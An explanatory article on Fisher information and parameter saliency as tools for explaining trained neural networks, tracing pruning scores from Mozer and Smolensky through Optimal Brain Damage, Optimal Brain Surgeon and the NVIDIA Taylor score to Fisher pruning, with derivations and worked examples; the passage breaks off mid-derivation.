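# Fisher information and parameter saliency: explaining a trained network with scores that began in pruning

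## What does Fisher information say about a trained network?

Fisher information and parameter saliency measure how strongly a trained neural network depends on its parameters, the weights and biases set by training. Fisher information comes from statistics and measures how fast a model's predicted probabilities change as its parameters change. Parameter saliency is the size of the loss gradient at each parameter for one example, which measures how fast the network's error on that example would change if the parameter changed. Researchers use both to explain a network's behaviour, such as which of an image classifier's millions of parameters its answer depends on when it labels a cat as a dog. Both measures are closely related to the scores engineers use in pruning, the removal of parameters to make a network smaller.

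### The network as a function

A classifier is a function of two things, an input $x$ and a long vector $\theta$ holding all the parameters. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds biases and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, a logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

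$$p(y=c\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A language model fits the same description, with the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary as the classes. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) set up their 8-billion-parameter Llama models this way in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*.

The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training lowers the average of this number, $L(\theta)$, over the training set. The gradient $g$ lists the rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Between them they predict the effect of a small change $d$ to the parameters:

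$$L(\theta+d)\approx L(\theta)+g^\top d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d.$$

Here $d$ may change only one weight or many weights at once in fixed proportions, which makes it a parameter direction.

### Inputs, parameters and training data

We can explain why a classifier labelled a picture "dog" in terms of the picture, the network or the training set. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives these three tasks separate names. Feature attribution identifies which parts of the input matter, for example by covering a patch of the picture with a grey square and checking whether the answer changes. Component attribution identifies which parts of the network matter, which can be neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Data attribution identifies which training examples matter, and the most direct test is to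 retrain the network without one of them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the three fields have reinvented one another's techniques, and the gradient shows why. Differentiating the output with respect to the pixels gives a heat map over one image, while differentiating it with respect to $\theta$ gives a number for every weight. The calculus is the same, but one result can't replace the other. A bright patch on the heat map may show that the ears mattered, but not which weights responded to them.

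Fisher information addresses the question about parameters. Zhang and colleagues' table of representative methods, sorted by technique, lists no second-order gradient methods for component attribution, but a Fisher score for a single weight would fit in that category.

### Defining the Fisher matrix

Take one input $x$ and write $u_y=\nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for the gradient of the log-probability of label $y$. There is one such vector for each possible label. The Fisher matrix for that input is the average of their outer products, with each label weighted by the probability the network gives it:

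$$F_x=\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\,u_y u_y^\top.$$

The outer product $u_yu_y^\top$ is the square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th derivative times the $j$-th. The formula uses the network's own predictions rather than the dataset's labels. Using the labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, explain why statisticians call this quantity "information". If moving the parameters in some direction doesn't change the model's distribution, no observation can help estimate where the parameters lie along that direction, and the Fisher information in that direction is zero. If the move changes the distribution a lot, each observation is informative. Someone studying a trained network has no parameters left to estimate, but can use the same quantity to measure how sensitive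 the model's distribution is to changes in the parameters.

The exact sense of "sensitivity" comes from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Between the predictions before and after a change $d$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big[\log p(y\mid x,\theta)-\log p(y\mid x,\theta+d)\big].$$

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. For small $d$, expand the second logarithm, writing $H_y$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$:

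$$\log p(y\mid x,\theta+d)\approx\log p(y\mid x,\theta)+u_y^\top d+\tfrac12 d^\top H_y d.$$

The leading terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx-\Big(\sum_y p\,u_y\Big)^{\!\top} d-\tfrac12\,d^\top\Big(\sum_y p\,H_y\Big)d.$$

The linear term vanishes. Since $u_y=\nabla p/p$, the sum $\sum_y p\,u_y$ equals $\sum_y\nabla p$, the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. For the quadratic term, differentiate $u_y=\nabla p/p$ once more to get $H_y=\nabla^2p/p-u_yu_y^\top$. Weighted by $p$ and summed, the first piece is the second derivative of the constant 1, again zero, and the second piece is $-F_x$. So

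$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top F_x\,d.$$

The KL divergence is not symmetric, but Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that its quadratic term is the same whichever of the two distributions comes first. Natural gradient descent, a training method that measures the length of a step by how far the predictions move, is based on this expansion. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), a recent example, uses the expansion to take longer steps along flat directions, where predictions barely change, and shorter ones along steep directions.

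The derivation assumes that second derivatives exist. Soen and Sun note that the ReLU breaks this assumption at zero, where it has a corner, so for ReLU networks it is safer to start from the outer-product definition, which needs only first derivatives.

The formula is accurate only when $d$ is small. Suppose a toy classifier has two classes and a single parameter, the logit, set to 0 so that both classes have probability 0.5. Its Fisher information is 0.25. If the parameter changes by 0.2, the formula predicts a divergence of 0.005, and the exact value is 0.00499. If it changes by 4, the formula predicts 2, but the exact value is about 1.33. Deleting a weight is often a large enough change to make the formula inaccurate. *Toy examples and pitfalls of the Fisher information matrix* (Price-Whelan, 2024) gives the same warning from astronomy. The matrix is a local Taylor expansion, so if the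 likelihood has many separate peaks, as when fitting a wave of unknown frequency to three data points, the curvature at one peak is a poor summary of the whole likelihood.

### Diagonal and off-diagonal entries

If weight $i$ alone changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12F_{ii}\epsilon^2$. The diagonal entry $F_{ii}$ therefore measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight. Because it is the average squared derivative, it is never negative and does not show whether the change makes the predictions better or worse.

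A weight's diagonal Fisher value also depends on the weight's scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the diagonal entries for the incoming weights fall by a factor of 100, and those for the outgoing weights rise by the same factor. Martens states the general principle that the Fisher matrix depends on how the parameters are written down, while the KL divergence does not. A ranking of weights by raw diagonal Fisher values therefore partly reflects their scales.

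If two weights move together, by $d_i$ and $d_j$, the divergence is about

$$\tfrac12\left(F_{ii}d_i^2+2F_{ij}d_id_j+F_{jj}d_j^2\right).$$

The off-diagonal entry $F_{ij}$ measures how changes to parameters $i$ and $j$ combine. If it is positive, changes of the same sign reinforce each other and changes of opposite sign partly cancel.

Fitting a straight line shows how much this can matter. For one data point at position $x$, with measurement error of size 1, Price-Whelan derives the Fisher matrix of the slope and the intercept:

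$$\begin{pmatrix}x^2&x\\x&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the slope rises by 1 and the intercept falls by $x$, the line still passes through the same height at that point, and the formula gives $x^2-2x^2+x^2=0$. Both diagonal entries are positive (unless $x=0$), so each parameter looks important by itself, even though this joint change has no effect. With eight data points, the cancellation is partial but still large. Price-Whelan's matrix has diagonal entries of about 10,823 and 157 and an off-diagonal entry of about 1,227. Its inverse gives standard errors of 0.028 for the slope and 0.234 for the intercept. Dropping the off-diagonal entries before inverting would give 0.0096 and 0.080, so each parameter would seem about three times more precisely determined than it is.

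The full Fisher information matrix can rarely be computed for a neural network. For 8 billion parameters, it has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. Soen and Sun describe the exact matrix as infeasible for large networks, especially since it has to be recomputed whenever the parameters change. The usual alternative is the diagonal approximation, which keeps one number per parameter and ignores all interactions between parameters. Other methods keep some of the interactions and look for the matrix's eigenvectors that give the combinations of weights to which the predictions are most sensitive.

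### One input or a whole dataset

The Fisher matrix for a dataset is the average of the matrices for its inputs, $F=\frac1N\sum_x F_x$. Some papers, including *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019), use the sum instead. This multiplies every entry by $N$ but does not change how they rank.

$F_x$ helps explain one prediction, while the average helps explain the network's behaviour on a collection of inputs and changes with that collection. For example, a weight that matters only for pictures of zebras can have a large entry in $F_x$ when $x$ is a picture of a zebra, but a tiny one in the average over a dataset with few zebras.

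The chain rule shows what goes into $F_x$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each parameter. Then

$$F_x=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. Two consequences follow. A classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent directions in which $F_x$ is not zero, since only differences between logits affect the softmax. Whatever the number of weights, almost every direction is harmless for one input, to second order, and it takes many inputs to fill in the matrix. The other consequence concerns confidence. With two classes the middle factor comes down to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when the network is 99% sure. Two inputs can have logits that respond identically to the weights and still differ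 25-fold in Fisher information. A low value may mean that the weights do little for this input, or only that the network is sure of its answer.

### When the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian

So far the Fisher matrix describes changes in predictions, whatever the right answers are. To connect it with the loss, apply the chain rule to the Hessian:

$$H=\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J+\sum_c r_c\,\nabla^2_\theta z_c\Big].$$

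The residual $r_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the correct class. The first part of the bracket, averaged over the data, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is an old approximation to the Hessian that keeps the curvature of the loss but leaves out the curvature of the network.

For a softmax classifier trained on the negative log-probability, that first part is exactly the Fisher matrix. This is because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits does not depend on the label, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows step by step, so it doesn't matter whether the labels come from the data or from the network's predictions. Martens extends the result to all losses that come from an exponential family (a broad class of distributions that also covers squared-error regression),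 provided the network's outputs are the family's natural parameters. For a classifier, this means counting the softmax as part of the loss.

The Fisher matrix equals the Hessian only if the residual part of the Hessian vanishes. This happens if the logits are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression, or if the network fits every example perfectly. It also happens if, for each input, the labels occur in the data as often as the network predicts, because the residuals then average to zero. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between the two matrices by the size of the residuals. For classifiers, however, the gap may close without becoming small relative to the Fisher matrix, because as confidence in the correct class approaches 1, the residual shrinks like $1-p$, and so does the factor $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher matrix.

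Martens also claims that the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists. This is true for the weights within one layer, but not for the whole matrix. A two-layer ReLU network with one active unit computes $z=w_2w_1x$, whose mixed second derivative with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $x$, so the Hessian includes a residual term between the layers that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits. The diagonal has no such term, and for an ordinary feed-forward ReLU classifier the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix and the Hessian agree.

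Outside these cases, the Fisher matrix only approximates the Hessian, and it cannot represent negative curvature because $d^\top Fd$ is never negative. When the approximation is good and the average gradient is near zero, the loss rises by about $\tfrac12d^\top Hd\approx\tfrac12d^\top Fd$. The same expression then estimates both how far the predictions move and how much the loss grows.

### Why the average gradient vanishes and the average square does not

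Training adjusts the parameters until the average gradient is roughly zero. Individual examples still have positive or negative gradients for a given weight, but these cancel in the average. Squared gradients are never negative, so they don't cancel. As Kunstner and colleagues describe it, the average squared gradient is the variance of the gradients across examples plus the square of their mean, and training removes only the mean. A weight whose gradients vary widely across examples can therefore have an average gradient of zero and a large average squared gradient. This is why scores for trained networks often use squared gradients or gradients for single examples.

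This argument has two exceptions. If a large network fits every training example almost perfectly, the individual gradients also shrink towards zero, and so do their squares. The average gradient, meanwhile, does not always shrink as training goes on. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports a 120-million-parameter language model whose gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of its run, and attributes the rise to an interaction between weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), normalisation layers and the learning-rate schedule. It is therefore worth checking that a large model's average gradient is near zero before relying on that assumption.

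### A two-weight example

Logistic regression is simple enough to do all of this by hand. It has two classes, 0 and 1, and gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(w^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In this example, the weights are $w=(2,-1)$, and the data contain a single input, $x=(1,2)$, labeled 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

The logit is $2\cdot1+(-1)\cdot2=0$, so the prediction is $\sigma(0)=0.5$, which matches the data.

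The gradient of the loss on one example is the predicted probability minus the label, times the input. For label 0 it is $(0.5-0)\cdot(1,2)=(0.5,\,1)$. For label 1 it is $(0.5-1)\cdot(1,2)=(-0.5,\,-1)$. The two labels are equally common, so the average gradient is $(0,0)$.

The outer product is the same for both gradients, because the minus signs cancel, and the Fisher matrix is therefore

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

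## How did pruning research come to score parameters?

Early pruning research was partly meant to explain networks. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky compared networks to brains, because when you open one up, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They proposed scoring each unit (a node in a layer) by how much the network's performance depends on it. Removing the low-scoring units would leave a network small enough to describe with a few rules.

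### A gate on every unit

Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of unit $i$ as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. A simpler score is the size of the unit's outgoing weights, but they list several ways in which it can mislead. The effects of large weights may cancel out. The units they feed into may be saturated, so that more input hardly changes their output. And if the unit's activity never varies, a bias could replace it.

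Measuring relevance directly takes a separate pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid this, they attached an imaginary gate $\alpha_i$ to each unit:

$$o_j=f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,o_i\Big).$$

Here $o_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $f$ is the unit's non-linear function. A gate of 1 leaves the unit as it is and a gate of 0 removes it. The relevance is therefore $E(\alpha_i=0)-E(\alpha_i=1)$, where $E$ is the error, and the slope at 1 gives a straight-line estimate of it:

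$$\hat\rho_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial\alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i=1}.$$

One backward pass gives this slope for every gate, while the gates stay at 1. By the chain rule, the slope on one example is $o_i\,\partial E/\partial o_i$, the unit's activity times the gradient of the error with respect to that activity. The 2017 Taylor score uses the same product but treats signs and averages differently.

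If $E$ is the squared error, the estimate is unreliable in well-trained networks because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the output approaches the target, even for units whose removal would greatly increase the error. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained on the squared error but computed relevance from the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink.

They showed the difference on a network with four binary inputs and two hidden units. One unit had learned a rule (answer yes if the first two inputs are on) and the other an exception (answer yes if all four are off). The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and its average relevance over 100 runs was 1.49, against 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the exception unit scored higher, at 0.033 against 0.029, because the network learns the exception last and most of the remaining gradient comes from that one case.

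Even with the absolute error, the estimate was better at ranking units than at predicting how much removing them would raise the error. In a task where only the first of four inputs matters, removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but the gate estimate was 0.46. The estimates for the other three inputs were correctly close to zero. Weight size would have been a worse guide, because the second input had a weight of 1.23, compared with 3.15 for the first.

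Mozer and Smolensky also used the score to find a rule. They trained a network to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, although the right two are enough. They repeatedly removed the least relevant input and retrained the network until two inputs remained. These two were sufficient in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time.

### Optimal Brain Damage

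Two years later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the idea to individual parameters. They defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the loss caused by deleting it, and estimated that change from the Taylor expansion. Written out entry by entry, the expansion is

$$\Delta L=\sum_i g_id_i+\tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}d_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}H_{ij}d_id_j+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

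Their network had about 2,600 parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, too many to compute comfortably in 1990. They simplified the formula with three assumptions, each with its own name. The "extremal" approximation assumes that training has reached a local minimum, where the gradient is zero and the first sum disappears. The "diagonal" approximation assumes that the cost of deleting several parameters is the sum of the costs of deleting each alone, which removes the third sum. The "quadratic" approximation drops the higher-order terms. Deleting parameter $k$ means setting $d_k=-w_k$, so what remains is

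$$s_k=\tfrac12H_{kk}w_k^2.$$

The diagonal approximation introduces no error when only one parameter is removed, because every cross term contains a $d_j$ that is zero. The approximation matters once several parameters are removed together.

The squared weight also corrects for the effect of scale on raw diagonal Fisher values. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the curvature and the squared weight by reciprocal factors, so the score stays the same.

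In the two-weight logistic regression with $w=(2,-1)$, the saliencies are roughly right for deleting one weight but wrong for deleting both. The Hessian equals the Fisher matrix, so the saliencies are $\tfrac12\cdot0.25\cdot2^2=0.5$ and $\tfrac12\cdot1\cdot(-1)^2=0.5$. Deleting either weight alone raises the average loss by 0.434. The saliencies sum to 1, but deleting both weights leaves the loss unchanged because the logit is 0 before and after. The sum omits the cross term, which is $-1$ and cancels the predicted rise.

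Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 free parameters and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones first. The sum of the saliencies predicted the loss well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted, which they attributed to both the off-diagonal and the higher-order terms. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and keep almost the same performance on training and test data.

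They also used the scores to study a network, which is closer to explanation than to compression. They charted the saliency of all 10,000 parameters in an earlier digit network and were surprised to find that several large groups were expendable. Removing the second-to-last layer halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. This was possible because the saliencies measured each parameter's effect on squared error, which is not quite the same as its effect on classification accuracy.

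### Letting the other weights adjust

Optimal Brain Damage keeps all other weights fixed when it deletes one. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), Hassibi and Stork introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletion. They kept the extremal and quadratic assumptions but dropped the diagonal one.

The task is to find the change $d$ that sets weight $q$ to zero at the lowest cost. With $e_q$ for the vector that has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, that means minimising $\tfrac12d^\top Hd$ subject to $e_q^\top d=-w_q$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into a single expression,

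$$\tfrac12d^\top Hd+\lambda\,(e_q^\top d+w_q).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $Hd=-\lambda e_q$, hence $d=-\lambda H^{-1}e_q$. The constraint then fixes $\lambda=w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. Substituting back gives the best change and its cost:

$$d=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad s_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

If $H$ is diagonal, $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $H_{qq}$ and the score is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise the score cannot be higher, because allowing the other weights to move never makes the best solution worse.

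In the two-weight example, this saliency is much lower. When the first weight goes from 2 to 0, the second can go from $-1$ to 0, which returns the logit to its old value, so the loss does not change. The Hessian in this example has no inverse, but Hassibi and Stork add a small constant to the diagonal before inverting, which gives a saliency close to zero. Optimal Brain Damage gives the same weight 0.5. Both scores are correct, but Optimal Brain Damage measures how much the network relies on the weight as it stands, while Hassibi and Stork's score measures how much the network would still need it after a slight adjustment. Someone who wants to explain the trained network usually wants to know how much it relies on the weight as it stands.

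The adjustment helped pruning a good deal. Hassibi and Stork trained small networks on XOR (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on) from different starting points. Optimal Brain Surgeon picked the right weight to delete every time, while the other methods sometimes deleted a weight that the network could not recover from losing, even with retraining. On three standard logic puzzles, the MONK's problems, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork suggested that one could read the underlying logical rules off networks this small. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were large in every problem they studied.

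Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse Hessian, which Hassibi and Stork compute in one pass through the data, ignoring the residual part of the Hessian as the Gauss-Newton approximation does. In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compare pruning methods by what they assume about the Hessian. Ranking by weight size amounts to assuming that the Hessian is the same in every direction, Optimal Brain Damage assumes that it is diagonal, and Optimal Brain Surgeon uses all of it. They also tried an intermediate version that kept only five directions of the inverse Hessian, but it left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three MONK's problems, compared with 14, 16 and 4 for the full method.

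The follow-up also extends the method from squared error to cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss that classifiers use. For this loss, the approximate Hessian is the Fisher matrix. Examples on which the network is confident count least in this matrix, although Hassibi and colleagues remark that they get the most weight. Their remark is true if we differentiate the output probability $p$, because the squared derivative is then weighted by $1/(p(1-p))$. But the derivative of $p$ contains a factor of $p(1-p)$, so squaring it makes the overall weight $p(1-p)$.

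### What "saliency" meant

By the late 1990s, "saliency" had a settled meaning. In *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997) define a weight's saliency as the increase in training error that removing it would cause. They treat the formula in *Optimal Brain Damage* as an estimate of that increase.

Saliency in pruning measures the effect of deleting a weight, while the gradient-based parameter saliency used in later work on explanation measures the effect of changing it slightly. A weight of exactly zero has no pruning saliency, because deleting it changes nothing, but it can still have a large gradient, in which case a small change to it would affect the loss.

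Gorodkin and colleagues also found that the second derivatives sometimes add little. They studied networks with one hidden layer, under the assumptions that the weights are normally distributed and that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. With enough training data, the saliency of a weight from an input to a hidden unit is then approximately proportional to

$$w_{ij}^2\,W_i^2,$$

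where $w_{ij}$ is the weight itself and $W_i$ the weight from that hidden unit to the output. Ranking the weights takes only these two magnitudes. The assumption about the inputs does most of the work here, because in real data some inputs vary more, or matter more, than others.

### The Taylor score

In the 2010s, engineers wanted networks that ran faster. Deleting whole filters helped, while deleting scattered weights did little because ordinary hardware still multiplied by the resulting zeros. In a convolutional network, a filter is a group of weights that slides over an image and produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position.

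Pavlo Molchanov's group at NVIDIA scored feature maps with first derivatives alone in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016). The paper appeared online in 2016 and at a conference in April 2017, and researchers usually cite it as Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2017). Readers can easily confuse it with a 2017 paper on sparse networks by a different researcher, Dmitry Molchanov, and his colleagues. That paper, *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017), does not use the first-derivative score, known as the Taylor score, but trains a separate noise level for each weight and drops the weights that end up as almost pure noise.

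VGG-16, an image classifier, has 4,224 convolutional feature maps and so $2^{4224}$ possible sets of maps to keep. Since nobody can test them all, Molchanov and colleagues at NVIDIA removed one map at a time. They wanted to approximate the best guide to the next removal, an oracle ranking made by removing each map in turn, measuring the loss on the training set, and putting the map back.

They distinguished two versions. "Oracle-loss" ranks maps by the signed change in loss, so maps whose removal lowers the loss are pruned first. "Oracle-abs" ranks them by the absolute change, so maps whose removal changes the loss least are pruned first. The two rankings differed in their fine-tuned VGG-16, where removing some maps lowered the training loss. Pruning by the absolute change preserved accuracy better, and they used it as the standard for all other scores.

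The Taylor score estimates the absolute change without removing anything. Let $h$ be an activation, the output of one unit. Setting it to zero changes it by $-h$, so to first order

$$L(h=0)\approx L(h)-h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\qquad |\Delta L|\approx\Big|h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\Big|.$$

This is the absolute value of the product that Mozer and Smolensky obtained from their gates. Molchanov and colleagues leave out the second-order term, mainly because it requires a lot of computation. They also argue that ReLU units tend to make the term small.

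A feature map $z$ has many positions, say $M$, and its score for one image is

$$\Theta(z)=\bigg|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}z_m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m}\bigg|.$$

The final score is the average of $\Theta$ over images. $\Theta$ takes the absolute value once per image, after combining the positions, so positive and negative contributions can cancel within an image but not across images. Cancelling within an image is right because removing the map removes the contributions from all positions at once.

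That second choice gets around the vanishing average gradient. Write $y$ for the product of activation and gradient. Optimal Brain Damage drops the first-order term because the average of $y$ is near zero after training. Molchanov and colleagues point out that $y$ still varies from image to image. If it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $|y|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. (This is proportional to the standard deviation, not to the variance as they state.) In the group's later paper, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues square the product instead and interpret the result as a diagonal Fisher value.

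As a result, the Taylor score estimates something slightly different from the oracle it is meant to match. The oracle averages the change in loss over images and then takes the absolute value, while the score takes the absolute value for each image and then averages. In the two-weight example, deleting the first weight lowers the loss by 0.566 when the label is 0 and raises it by 1.434 when the label is 1. The average change is 0.434, but the average size of the change is 1. Weight times gradient has size 1 for both labels, so the Taylor score is also 1. A feature map that helps on half the images and hurts equally on the rest would get a high Taylor score but rank low under the oracle.

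### Agreement with the oracle

Raw Taylor scores are hard to compare between layers. One reason is the factor $1/M$, since the feature maps in a network's early layers usually have many more positions than those in its late layers. Molchanov and colleagues therefore divide each score by the root of the summed squares of all scores in its layer:

$$\hat\Theta(z_k)=\frac{\Theta(z_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\Theta(z_j)^2}}.$$

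To test the scores, they took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on Birds-200, a set of nearly 6,000 training images and 5,700 test images of 200 bird species. It reached 72.2% test accuracy. They then computed the oracle ranking and compared it with each score by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They did the same for AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier, on ImageNet itself, using 5,000 training images for the oracle. Across all layers, the correlations with the absolute oracle were:

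| Network and data | Normalised by layer? | Taylor score | Optimal Brain Damage | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | No | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | No | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Yes | 0.55 | not reported | 0.44 |

On the bird data, normalisation turns the Taylor score from nearly useless into the best of the group. Within single layers, where normalisation makes no difference, the Taylor score agreed with the oracle more closely than Optimal Brain Damage did in every layer, with an average of 0.73 against 0.59. Its agreement ranged from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. The score therefore works well for comparing feature maps in the same layer, and most of its errors come from comparing maps in different layers.

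On ImageNet, Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.72 without normalisation, and even plain weight size, at 0.67, did better than the normalised Taylor score. Normalisation also gives every layer the same total of squared scores, which hides any real difference in how much the layers matter. Molchanov and colleagues reported in 2019 that normalisation fails in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow.

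The Taylor score was clearly faster to compute, since ordinary training already produces the activations and gradients it needs. Optimal Brain Damage also needs the diagonal of the Hessian, which Molchanov and colleagues estimated by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s. In their implementation, scoring with Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long as with the Taylor score, and the whole pruning process took 3 times as long. They acknowledge that a better implementation might be only 50% slower.

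### Pruning and fine-tuning in turn

Molchanov and colleagues rescored the feature maps after every removal. On the bird images, they removed the lowest-scoring map, trained the network on 30 batches of 32 images, and repeated this until the network was small enough. Rescoring accounts for some of the interactions between maps that the score ignores. If two maps do the same job, each may look dispensable while the other is present, but once one is gone, the other's score can rise. They could also favour speed by slightly lowering the scores of maps that take many operations to compute. On this task, the Taylor score kept accuracy highest over almost the whole range of network sizes, with Optimal Brain Damage slightly behind.

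Their most practical test was a network that recognised 25 hand gestures in video. It was 80.7% accurate but needed 37.8 billion operations per inference, too many for a small embedded processor. Pruning cut this to 3.0 billion, a 12.6-fold reduction. It also raised the error rate by nearly 6 points, but further fine-tuning brought accuracy back up to 78.2%, 2.5 points below the original. On a laptop graphics chip, the time per inference fell from 438 to 85 milliseconds, so the network ran about 5 times faster, a smaller gain than the reduction in operations.

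Fine-tuning makes it hard to judge the scores from these results, because it can repair the damage from a bad choice of what to prune. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned AlexNet on ImageNet, networks pruned by Taylor score were only 0 to 4 points more accurate than randomly pruned ones with the same number of operations. Raising the number of training updates between removals from 100 to 1,000 improved both methods significantly.

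Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, examined this on a much larger scale, with 37,000 trained models. They pruned each network in many different ways, usually removing half the filters in every layer, and recorded the training loss straight afterwards. Then they retrained the pruned networks and checked whether those with the lowest loss before retraining performed best after it. The correlation was negligible for ResNet56, a 56-layer network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, and for larger networks. They attribute this mainly to the growing difficulty of the tasks, and think the assumption was nearly true for the simple problems of the 1980s.

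The result undermines the idea that the loss change from removing a filter predicts how well the network will do after retraining. It does not settle how well the NVIDIA procedure works, because Feng and colleagues removed all the filters in one step, without rescoring them. Explaining a trained network involves no retraining, so the immediate change in loss is the quantity of interest.

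## Is the Taylor pruning score a form of Fisher information?

The Taylor score and Optimal Brain Damage are closely related estimates of how removing part of a network affects the loss, even though the Taylor score uses only first derivatives of the loss and Optimal Brain Damage uses only second derivatives. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) derives a score made of squared gradients, called Fisher pruning, from the expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage. Applied to feature maps, Fisher pruning uses the same derivatives as the 2017 Taylor score but squares them instead of taking absolute values.

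Theis and colleagues worked at Twitter and wanted a faster network for predicting where people look in a picture. (Researchers in that field call a map of predicted gaze a "saliency map", which is unrelated to the saliency of parameters.)

### From second derivatives to squared gradients

To second order, removing parameter $k$ changes the loss by

$$\Delta L\approx-g_kw_k+\tfrac12H_{kk}w_k^2.$$

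Like Le Cun and colleagues, Theis and colleagues assume that training has reached a minimum, where the average gradient $g_k$ is zero, so they drop the first term. They also tried keeping that term, but pruning worked less well.

The next step replaces the Hessian entry $H_{kk}$. For one example, differentiating the negative log-probability twice gives

$$-\frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial w_k^2}=\Big(\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial w_k}\Big)^2-\frac1p\,\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial w_k^2}.$$

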